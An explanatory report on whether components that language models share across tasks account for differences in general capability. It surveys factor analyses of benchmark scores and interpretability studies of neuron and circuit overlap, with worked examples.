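# Do shared internal features explain why some AI models are more capable than others?

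## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a passage continues. Its developers design the training procedure but don't write the finished program by hand, so the design does not reveal how the model adds two numbers or translates a sentence. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the numbers inside a model while it runs. Studies have repeatedly found that a model uses some of its internal parts on many different tasks. Models also differ widely in how well they perform across many tasks. The better models may be better because they share more of their internal parts across tasks, but few studies have tested this directly.

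The question of whether shared internal features explain why some AI models are more capable than others combines two questions, which are what components a model needs to do its tasks and what differences between models make one better than another. Removing the engine from any car shows that the car needs it to move. But two cars with identical engines can differ in speed because one is lighter or has better gearing, and removing their engines won't reveal this. Engines do differ across a wider range of cars, and those differences may explain much of the variation in speed, but finding out requires comparing cars.

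*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of work on what models need. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered most to each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning in six capable models. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, while tasks from different domains shared only 3.0%. The pattern was similar in all six models, so it does little to explain why one might outscore another. The one weak model they examined, GPT-2, did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks and lacked the finer divisions between kinds of reasoning. That comparison is between models that can do the tasks and one that cannot, so it doesn't explain the differences among capable models.

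Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports the finding that most invites the inference that sharing more internal features makes a model more capable. When researchers at the company asked Claude models for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its patterns between languages as a smaller model did. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar rise between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Anthropic added only that studying this kind of sharing is important for understanding reasoning that generalises across domains. Comparing a larger model with a smaller one cannot justify the inference about capability, because so much else differs between them.

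### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons transform the information at each position. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, so researchers can change one contribution and see how this affects later computation. This report uses *component* to mean any identifiable internal part, whether a neuron, an attention head or a feature.

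A *neuron* is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A neuron that is active on two tasks may therefore be doing unrelated work in each.

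A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's activity, usually spread over many neurons, that represents something interpretable, such as smallness or the state of Texas. Researchers usually work from the assumption that h, the list of activations at some point in the model, is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. A model can have many more features than neurons because the directions may overlap a little. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples.

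Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. One part of it turns h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and another part rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

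Here D is the dictionary, which has one direction per feature. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favors having few active features. Training finds one workable decomposition among many.

A *circuit* is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carry out a task. For instance, Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found one path that computes the rough size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. The two combine to give 95. Descriptions of circuits are seldom complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

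*Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's activity to see how much performance falls. The replacement can be zero, the component's average value, or the value it takes on a slightly different input. The importance of a set of components is the intact model's score minus its score with those components replaced. Han's group checked their overlap figures by replacing the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measuring accuracy on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

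A *shared component* is one that a model uses on many different tasks. "Used" can mean either that the component is active on a task or that it is causally needed for it. A component can be active without being needed, since the model may get the same result by another route or ignore the component's output. Recording activity establishes whether a component is active, while ablation and related interventions give evidence about whether it is needed. A measure of sharing therefore has to specify which sense it counts.

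The *seed* is the set of random numbers from which training starts. Runs that differ only in seed show the effect of chance, so if two models differ by no more than such runs do, chance is enough to explain the difference. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Researchers can compare checkpoints from a single run to see whether sharing rises before, with or after performance.

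A sparse autoencoder's features depend partly on its random seed, which makes it harder to compare models by their features. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders with the same design and data but different seeds often share fewer than half their features, though frequent and clear-cut features tend to be stable. So a difference between two models in the proportion of shared features could come partly from the autoencoders.

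### What "capability" means

The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. Nobody can test the whole range, so researchers infer capability from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests made of a fixed set of tasks.

That inference is familiar from psychology. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats a capability as a construct: a quantity that nobody can measure directly, in the way one measures a person's height, but can estimate from several imperfect indicators. The basic model is

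x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its underlying capabilities, L a table of how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and e the error. A mathematics benchmark may contain wrongly marked answers, or questions that a model met during training. With many benchmarks, such errors should partly cancel. But if mathematics scores correlate with history scores as strongly as with one another, the data give no reason to speak of a separate mathematical capability at all.

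Item response theory, another way of estimating capability, uses the record of which questions each model answered correctly to estimate each model's capability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with capability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). This chance is 50% when θ equals b and about 73% when θ is one unit higher. Because the capability estimates take difficulty into account, researchers can place models that answered different but overlapping sets of questions on one scale, which they cannot do with plain percentages.

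Models that do well on one of the benchmarks researchers have examined usually do well on the rest, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor, summarises much of that pattern. "General capability" here means a model's overall standing across many different benchmarks, which depends on the benchmarks chosen and the other models in the sample. Because it describes only scores, it doesn't establish whether anything inside the models corresponds to it.

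### The strong claim, the weak claim and the rival

The *strong claim* is that shared components cause general capability. One model does better than another across many tasks because more of its tasks use shared components, or because those components are better. If that is right, changing how much a model shares, while holding its size and training data fixed, should change its scores on many tasks at once. An ablation that damages performance on many tasks does not establish the strong claim, because it would have the same effect in a good model and a mediocre one.

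The *weak claim* is that a measure of sharing predicts general capability across models, whether or not sharing causes it. To test this, researchers can compute the measure for a set of models and check whether it predicts their benchmark scores, preferably for models that were not used to fit the relation. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) runs a similar test, but with a measure of something other than sharing. It computes a numerical signature from each model's internals, then predicts a new model's scores by averaging those of the models in a reference pool with the most similar signatures, giving closer matches more weight. Such a method could predict well merely because similar models tend to have similar origins, so accurate predictions would not show why the models score as they do.

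The *rival* explanation is that sharing and capability both follow from scale and data, much as shoe size and reading ability in schoolchildren both follow from age. Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the amount of computation used in training. Test scores alone give good reason to take this explanation seriously. Kearns took the scores of models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks and found that a standard analysis produced one dominant factor. Model size alone predicted nearly half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474). An estimate of capability can therefore largely reflect parameter count, and anything else that grows with parameter count will then seem to explain capability.

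Size explains only part of why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could come from shared components, but it could equally come from the quantity and quality of the training data, which parameter count does not capture. It therefore doesn't favour the strong claim over the rival.

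Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes a similar distinction. Scores on different benchmarks might rise together because of a shared mechanism, or because the models learned from much the same text and later models are better than earlier ones. The shared mechanisms Krakauer has in mind, the transformer architecture and the training objective, are common to almost every language model. They might explain why a model's abilities go together, but they could hardly explain why one transformer outperforms another unless they work better in some models than in others.

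The weak claim and the rival can both be true, in which case sharing predicts capability because it tracks scale and data. In a possible intermediate case, scale raises capability by raising sharing. Comparing large models with small ones cannot distinguish this case from the rival, because scale, sharing and capability rise together in both. Distinguishing them requires models of equal size and equal training data, or an experiment that changes sharing directly.

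### Why the answer matters

If a measure of sharing tracked general capability, inspecting a model could reveal something that tests miss. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and that two models with the same outputs may produce them by quite different computations, one robust and one brittle. Benchmarks also stop separating models once several score close to 100%, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of this.

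The same study recovered much of the missing information without examining the models' internals, which sets a standard that an internal measure would have to meet. The researchers gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts in which different models had correctly solved the same easy problems, and used its comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder ones. The error was about a fifth of that from the saturated scores alone. Reading transcripts is also easier than tracing circuits. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

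Transcript judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and were trained in a new way. The weak claim has a similar weakness. If a measure of sharing predicted capability only because both followed scale, it could fail when a new training method raised capability without adding parameters. If the strong claim were true, the measure would be more likely to keep working after such a change, and developers would have a reason to build models that share more features.

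## The general factor in model test scores

Testing whether shared components explain general capability requires a measure of that capability, usually the general factor. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single underlying quantity influenced all the scores. Researchers now apply the same analysis to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

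### How to extract a factor

The starting point is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Researchers rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. They then compute the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The one-factor model is the equation x = Lf + e with a single capability:

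score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a single number for each model, and the loading is a single number for each benchmark. The remainder includes both error and a model's special strengths in one subject. If the remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings, because they share only the factor.

Suppose that mathematics scores correlate 0.72 with coding scores and 0.63 with history scores, and that coding and history scores correlate 0.56. If the loadings for mathematics, coding and history are a, b and c, then ab = 0.72, ac = 0.63 and bc = 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.81, so a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.7. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9 standard deviations above average in mathematics, 0.8 in coding and 0.7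 in history. If it actually scores 1.2 in mathematics, the remainder is 0.3. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance (its squared spread) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

Three loadings can fit these three correlations exactly, so the example doesn't test the one-factor model. Ten benchmarks do test it, because ten loadings then have to fit 45 correlations.

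Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. Kearns points out that this method makes no allowance for remainders, so it counts part of them towards the first dimension. On the three benchmarks above, it would give 76% instead of 65%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

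Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle each benchmark's column of scores separately, which removes any relation between benchmarks, and keep only the dimensions that explain more variance than the corresponding ones in the shuffled tables.

### One dominant factor or several

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping data, every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five benchmarks in a core set covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. In a principal component analysis of their scores on this set, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

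*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found much the same result in a larger analysis, using a method that does allow for remainders. It analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for a set of graduate-level science questions.

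Both results depend on which benchmarks go into the table. Haznitrama and colleagues also had ten models complete grids of shapes, a classic test of human reasoning. Scores on this visual puzzle correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That estimate is very rough because it comes from only ten models, but including more visual tests in the table might well have produced a weaker general factor.

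The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to weaker correlations between benchmark scores, though the scores themselves kept rising. The first dimension explained 92% of the variance on the five core benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the difference to specialisation, as developers began to tune models for code and to adopt different designs. But seven models are very few, and the rise in average scores from 59% to 80% could also explain the drop. Higher scores left less room for models to differ, and correlations tend to weaken when that happens. The paper also gives a lower figure, 64%, for models released from September 2024 on, but it rests on four models and four benchmarks, too few for parallel analysis. Wherever Krakauer could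 apply that test, only the first dimension passed.

Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor that explained 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

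Much of the disagreement probably comes from which tasks and models the studies included. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that measure only how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. They also included models both with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). One factor can't describe both sets of scores when a common kind of training pushes them in opposite directions. The other studies used no tests of plain text prediction.

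The number of factors found also depends on the method and on the number of models. The three factors in the 2023 study were positively correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a further analysis could have placed a general factor above them. The three-factor solution had a poor statistical fit, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. In a very large sample, even minor factors can be distinguished from chance. Kearns had 4,395 models and 19 tasks, and parallel analysis supported five factors, though the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together. A dominant first factor is thus a much more stable finding than any particular number of factors.

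### Size and release date

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate simply because later models are better at everything. Suppose two benchmarks share nothing except that their scores rise over time. Release date then replaces the factor in the formula, and the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their correlations with date. In Krakauer's data, date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic and 72% in graduate-level science. The correlations with date are the square roots of these shares, about 0.69 and 0.85, so date alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 between the two benchmarks.

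Dates are a proxy for larger models, more computation, better data and better training methods. Kearns cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computation used to train language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since the transformer appeared in 2017.

Krakauer removed the time trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing only how far each model fell above or below the line. On the five core benchmarks, all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. The first dimension's share dropped from 90% to 77%, but the dimension still passed parallel analysis. So some models are better across the board than others of the same age.

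This could still be an effect of size. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model together, so correcting for date doesn't account for their difference in size. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, since many developers keep them secret.

Studies of openly available models can examine the role of model size directly. Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor correlated 0.54 with parameter count, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns fitted a separate S-shaped curve for each task, relating accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Subtracting these curves shrank the first dimension by only about a fifth.

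Kearns then built a model meant to separate scale from capability. Each capability depends partly on size,

capability = weight × log(parameters) + residual

and each score depends on the capabilities plus an error specific to the task. This allows size to raise capabilities without treating every quirk of a task as a capability. Because accuracy can't rise above 100%, and a model that guesses still gets some answers right, Kearns also converted the scores to a scale without those limits. The analysis without either change had produced the dominant factor with 72% of the explained variance. With both changes, the three largest factors took 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model scale.

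The thesis's comparisons cast doubt on this conclusion. Kearns also ran a version that converted the scores but left size out, and its three largest factors took 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as when size was included. Converting the scores was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. The new factors also still followed model size. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing and rose in fairly small models, while the third was strongest on tasks that require tracking many steps and appeared mostly in the largest models, so the factors may partly just sort tasks by difficulty.

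Another experiment in the thesis gives better evidence that general capability is more than size. Kearns set aside one task at a time and predicted how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on it. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from the models' scores on the other 18 tasks. The new model reduced the error further, to 1.16, but this last reduction was not statistically significant.

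Training data could explain that extra information, and none of these studies properly controlled for it. Burnell and colleagues found almost no relation between their factors and the amount of text a model was trained on. But the models with known figures were all trained on between 180 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), a range too narrow to reveal much. Many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of one another, with the same size, much the same training data and nearly the same internals. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, but Kearns kept every model with complete results.

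### Three explanations and their predictions

Psychologists have offered three main explanations of the general factor in people, and each predicts different findings inside language models.

Spearman proposed that a single common cause affects every score and that individuals differ in how much of it they have. If this is true of language models, some measurable property should rise and fall with the general factor. Scores on different benchmarks should no longer correlate among models matched on that property, and an experiment that changed it should move each score in proportion to its loading on the factor. The strong claim is a common-cause explanation in which the property is the quality or use of shared components. The rival explanation also has a common cause, scale and data, so finding a general factor gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

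If a single cause explained the scores, removing it should also leave the remainders uncorrelated. When Krakauer removed the first dimension, competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated 0.53 with coding. Most other pairs became negatively correlated, mostly because of how the calculation works. The first dimension weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on some must be below zero on others. This alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The two positive correlations are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that some benchmarks have more in common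 than the general factor. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and science was 0.92 in one group of seven models and 0.13 in the other, so it may not be stable.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling explanation, in which the mind contains many small processes and each test draws on some of them. Tests correlate because their selections overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally variable processes, whose quality varies independently across individuals. Each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random, and a score is the sum of their qualities. Two tests will share 36 processes on average, so their average correlation will be 36/60, or 0.6. All the tests correlate positively, which produces a general factor even though no process need be part of every test. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway put forward in 2016, is a later explanation of the same kind.

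For language models, sampling predicts that scores on two tasks should correlate more closely across models the more components both tasks need. Han's group found that tasks from different domains shared only 3.0% of their most important neurons. If only those neurons mattered, the calculation above would give correlations of a few hundredths, far below those in benchmark tables. But the group counted only the top 0.1% of neurons, so the true overlap could be much larger. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because more training probably improves most of a model's processes at once. Scores would then correlate even if no two tasks shared any process.

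The third explanation, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed for humans in 2006, is that abilities reinforce one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes further reading easier, so abilities that begin unrelated become correlated. Something similar could happen in models if learning to write code helped them learn mathematics. If so, correlations between abilities across many training runs should be weak at early checkpoints and stronger at later ones. Holding back one ability during training should also hold back the others. Yet ablating the circuit for that ability in the finished model might not harm the others, because by then each could have its own circuit.

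All three explanations can produce the same correlations, so scores alone cannot distinguish between them. Two of them allow a general factor even if no single component is used in every task.

### The comparison with people

One objection is that a factor in models need not mean what it means in people, even if the arithmetic is identical. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers can measure how general a model is without supposing that anything called intelligence lies behind its scores. They define generality first as the model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

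generality = average over tasks t of f(t)

where f(t) is the model's performance on task t. The alternative, which they call realism, supposes that all these performances derive from one underlying property of the model. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer simply trains for all three sports and succeeds, while another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. This supports their point that measuring breadth requires no common cause. It doesn't show that there isn't one, because the incompatible demands are an assumption of the story. The strong positive correlations between benchmarks suggest that the tasks models do are seldom incompatible in that way.

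The models that researchers study also differ from a sample of people. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models in circulation change quickly. Krakauer adds that developers work to improve scores on known benchmarks, which could make scores rise together in a way that has no counterpart in human development.

Models and people can also find the same task hard for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes needlessly. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so memory was their main difficulty. The ten models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. Across versions of the tests, only two of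 the ten models had a pattern of difficulty similar to people's. The general factor summarises many such scores, so it can also have different causes in models and people.

Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their 12 tests included nothing spatial, which may have inflated the general factor, but they argue that the narrow range of tests can't fully explain its strength. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73. For people it is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate by only 0.55 to 0.60. Some of this gap comes from differences in reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks the same individuals. The model tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and had a median reliability of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the parts of a human intelligence test at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Low reliability lowers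 the measured correlation, and correcting for this would raise the human average to about 0.6, still well below the figure for models.

The reply shows that models differ in a general way, whatever the reason. It can't show that the reason is the same as in people, and psychologists still disagree about what the reason is in people. Ilić and Gignac don't call their factor "intelligence" because it may instead reflect achievement, meaning that some models may have learned more than others about everything the tests cover.

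## Components that many tasks depend on

If sharing explains general capability, different tasks must depend on many of the same components. Test scores can't show whether they do, so researchers have to identify the components a model needs for each of two tasks and count how many are needed for both. In some studies, unrelated tasks share almost no components, while in others, damaging the components for one task harms an unrelated task as much as it harms the first. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things.

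### How to measure dependence and overlap

Researchers start with pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In an arithmetic task, a pair might be 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The prompts in each pair have the same length and format, so differences in the model's activity mostly reflect whatever determines the answer.

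The direct way to test a neuron is to run the model on the original prompt, replace that neuron's activity with its value from the alternative prompt, and see how far the output shifts towards the alternative answer. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and the models in these studies have hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients. Each neuron's score is

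score = (a − a′) × g

Here a is the neuron's activity on the original prompt and a′ is its activity on the alternative prompt. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative answer grows as the neuron's activity rises.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might respond more strongly to the plural, with activities of 4.0 and 0.5, but if its activity has no effect on the choice of verb, its gradient is 0 and so is its score. A neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the two prompts and influences the answer. The score is an estimate, because a gradient is exact only for very small changes. Some researchers average the gradient over several points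 between the two activities, which usually improves the estimate.

Researchers then add up each neuron's scores over all the prompts in a task and keep the top fraction, such as 0.1%. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Suppose the top five neurons for three tasks are:

- addition: 3, 8, 12, 20, 31
- subtraction: 3, 8, 20, 44, 57
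- naming emotions: 8, 60, 71, 82, 95

Addition and subtraction share three of the seven different neurons on their lists, an overlap of 43%. Each shares only neuron 8 with the emotion task, an overlap of 1/9, or 11%.

Neuron 8 is on every list, so it is a small core serving all three tasks. But if the emotion task's neurons were 12, 44, 71, 82 and 95, all three overlaps would stay the same and no neuron would be on every list. So overlaps between pairs of tasks can't show that a core exists, though low overlaps do limit how large it could be.

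The last step checks the estimates against the model's behaviour by ablating the top neurons for one task while the model performs another.

### Sharing within domains

Han and colleagues followed these steps in six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of the 46 tasks covered grammar and word meaning, 20 covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine covered the physical world, and nine covered people's feelings, goals and relationships. They used a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The top 0.1% was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model's size.

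For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 12.9%, the average within domains, means that about 23% of the neurons on each list are also on the other. The 3.0% average across domains means that about 6% are. Both the overlap and the accuracy lost under ablation varied by domain:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
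|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant.

Han and colleagues compared how the six models ranked pairs of tasks by overlap, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Tau averaged 0.70, so any two models' rankings agreed, on average, about 85% of the time on which of two pairs of tasks overlapped more. For the effects of ablation, tau was 0.59.

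Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlap without any common reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks automatically, first by neuron overlap and then by the similarity of their prompts. Groups based on neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on the best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39. After the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning, tasks from the same domain still overlapped more than others, but the remaining difference was smallest, at 0.14 standard deviations, with that same measure. The subject matter of the prompts may account for a good part of the overlap within domains. The format may contribute too, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples.

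The accuracy losses also depend on the ablation method. The researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its value from the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried replacing it with the neuron's average value, which only removes information. The loss within formal reasoning then fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The top neurons evidently help decide between answers, but the model can often find the right answer without them.

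A different method has also shown sharing between related tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ablated units that were especially active during reasoning about other people's minds. They found that 20 models also became worse at working out implied meanings.

The low overlap across domains means that few of the top 0.1% of neurons could belong to a core that serves every task. Any neuron on all 46 lists would be shared by every pair of tasks. Language tasks overlapped with tasks from other domains by only 1.0% on average, so at most about 2% of each list could belong to such a core, or roughly 25 to 50 neurons out of more than a million.

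### What the top 0.1% leaves out

A larger core could lie below the cut-off, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and shorter lists. The last column of the table below gives the expected overlap between two random lists, which is p/(2 − p) when each list contains a fraction p of all neurons.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Two random lists |
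|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Overlap across domains roughly quadrupled from the strictest cut-off to the loosest, and chance explains only about a third of the rise. Overlap within domains barely changed. So the neurons that matter most to a task are fairly specialised, and slightly less important ones are more likely to help with other tasks too. If a shared core consisted of many neurons that each contribute a little, most of them would fall outside the top 0.1%.

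Ablation gives some support to the idea that many tasks depend on the same components. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy on tasks from other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the top 0.1%. Widely shared neurons could explain the larger loss, but so could ablating fifty times as many neurons.

At every cut-off, tasks from different domains share more neurons than random lists would. Even at 0.1%, the overlap is about 60 times what would be expected by chance. That comparison overstates the sharing somewhat, because the formula treats all neurons as equally likely to appear on a list, but the top neurons for every domain were mostly in the middle and later layers.

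Even the loosest cut-off gives too little sharing for sampling alone to explain the correlations between benchmarks. An overlap of 10.2% means that two tasks share about 19% of their neurons, so the simple sampling calculation gives a correlation of about 0.19, far below the actual correlations.

Longer lists would not reveal every kind of core, because attribution patching with paired prompts finds only the components that decide which answer the model gives. Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever a prompt poses a problem, and the model can't answer without it. Its activity would be the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so a − a′ would be zero and so would its score. A general-purpose component could easily be of this kind, needed equally for both answers and therefore missed.

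Han and colleagues also counted only neurons, and only their activity at the last position of the prompt. Their lists therefore exclude attention heads and any neuron activity at earlier positions.

### Heads, blocks and connections

Studies that count larger parts of the model find more sharing between unrelated tasks, or at least a different pattern of sharing. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) examined the connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks concerned language itself, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The others used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

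For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activity outside it with activity from the alternative prompt. This is a stricter test than listing important neurons, because the circuit has to be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

In the human brain, by many accounts, a single network handles all aspects of language. If models were similar, circuits for language tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with circuits for other tasks. Hanna and colleagues found only a slight difference, with a median overlap of 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and another kind of task. The corresponding averages in Han's study were 9.9% and 1.0%.

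The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Three of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used were versions of one problem, choosing between "this hat" and "these hats". Hanna and colleagues used more varied language tasks. Two of their tasks were near-duplicates, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, and these overlapped by 43%. A domain's average overlap therefore depends on how many close variants it contains.

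Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for remembering the colours of listed objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 24% (0.71/3.00).

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. They measured this as

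faithfulness = (c − b) / (f − b)

where c is the circuit's performance on the other task, f is the full model's performance, and b is performance when the whole model runs on the alternative prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The median was 0.11 from one language task to another and 0.14 between two tasks of the other kind. It was only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. So language circuits can do some of one another's work, though typically only about a tenth of it. When the researchers repeated the test with whole heads and blocks, and then with neurons, the language tasks formed a distinct group in both cases.

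The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits may share only a few connections, but those few may account for much of the model's performance on both tasks. Faithfulness gives those connections more weight, so it is the more relevant measure of whether tasks depend on the same mechanism.

Hanna and colleagues found that all the circuits in a given model included every one of its blocks of neurons. They call these shared blocks an "MLP backbone", after multi-layer perceptron, the technical name for such a block. When they excluded the connections common to all the tasks, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

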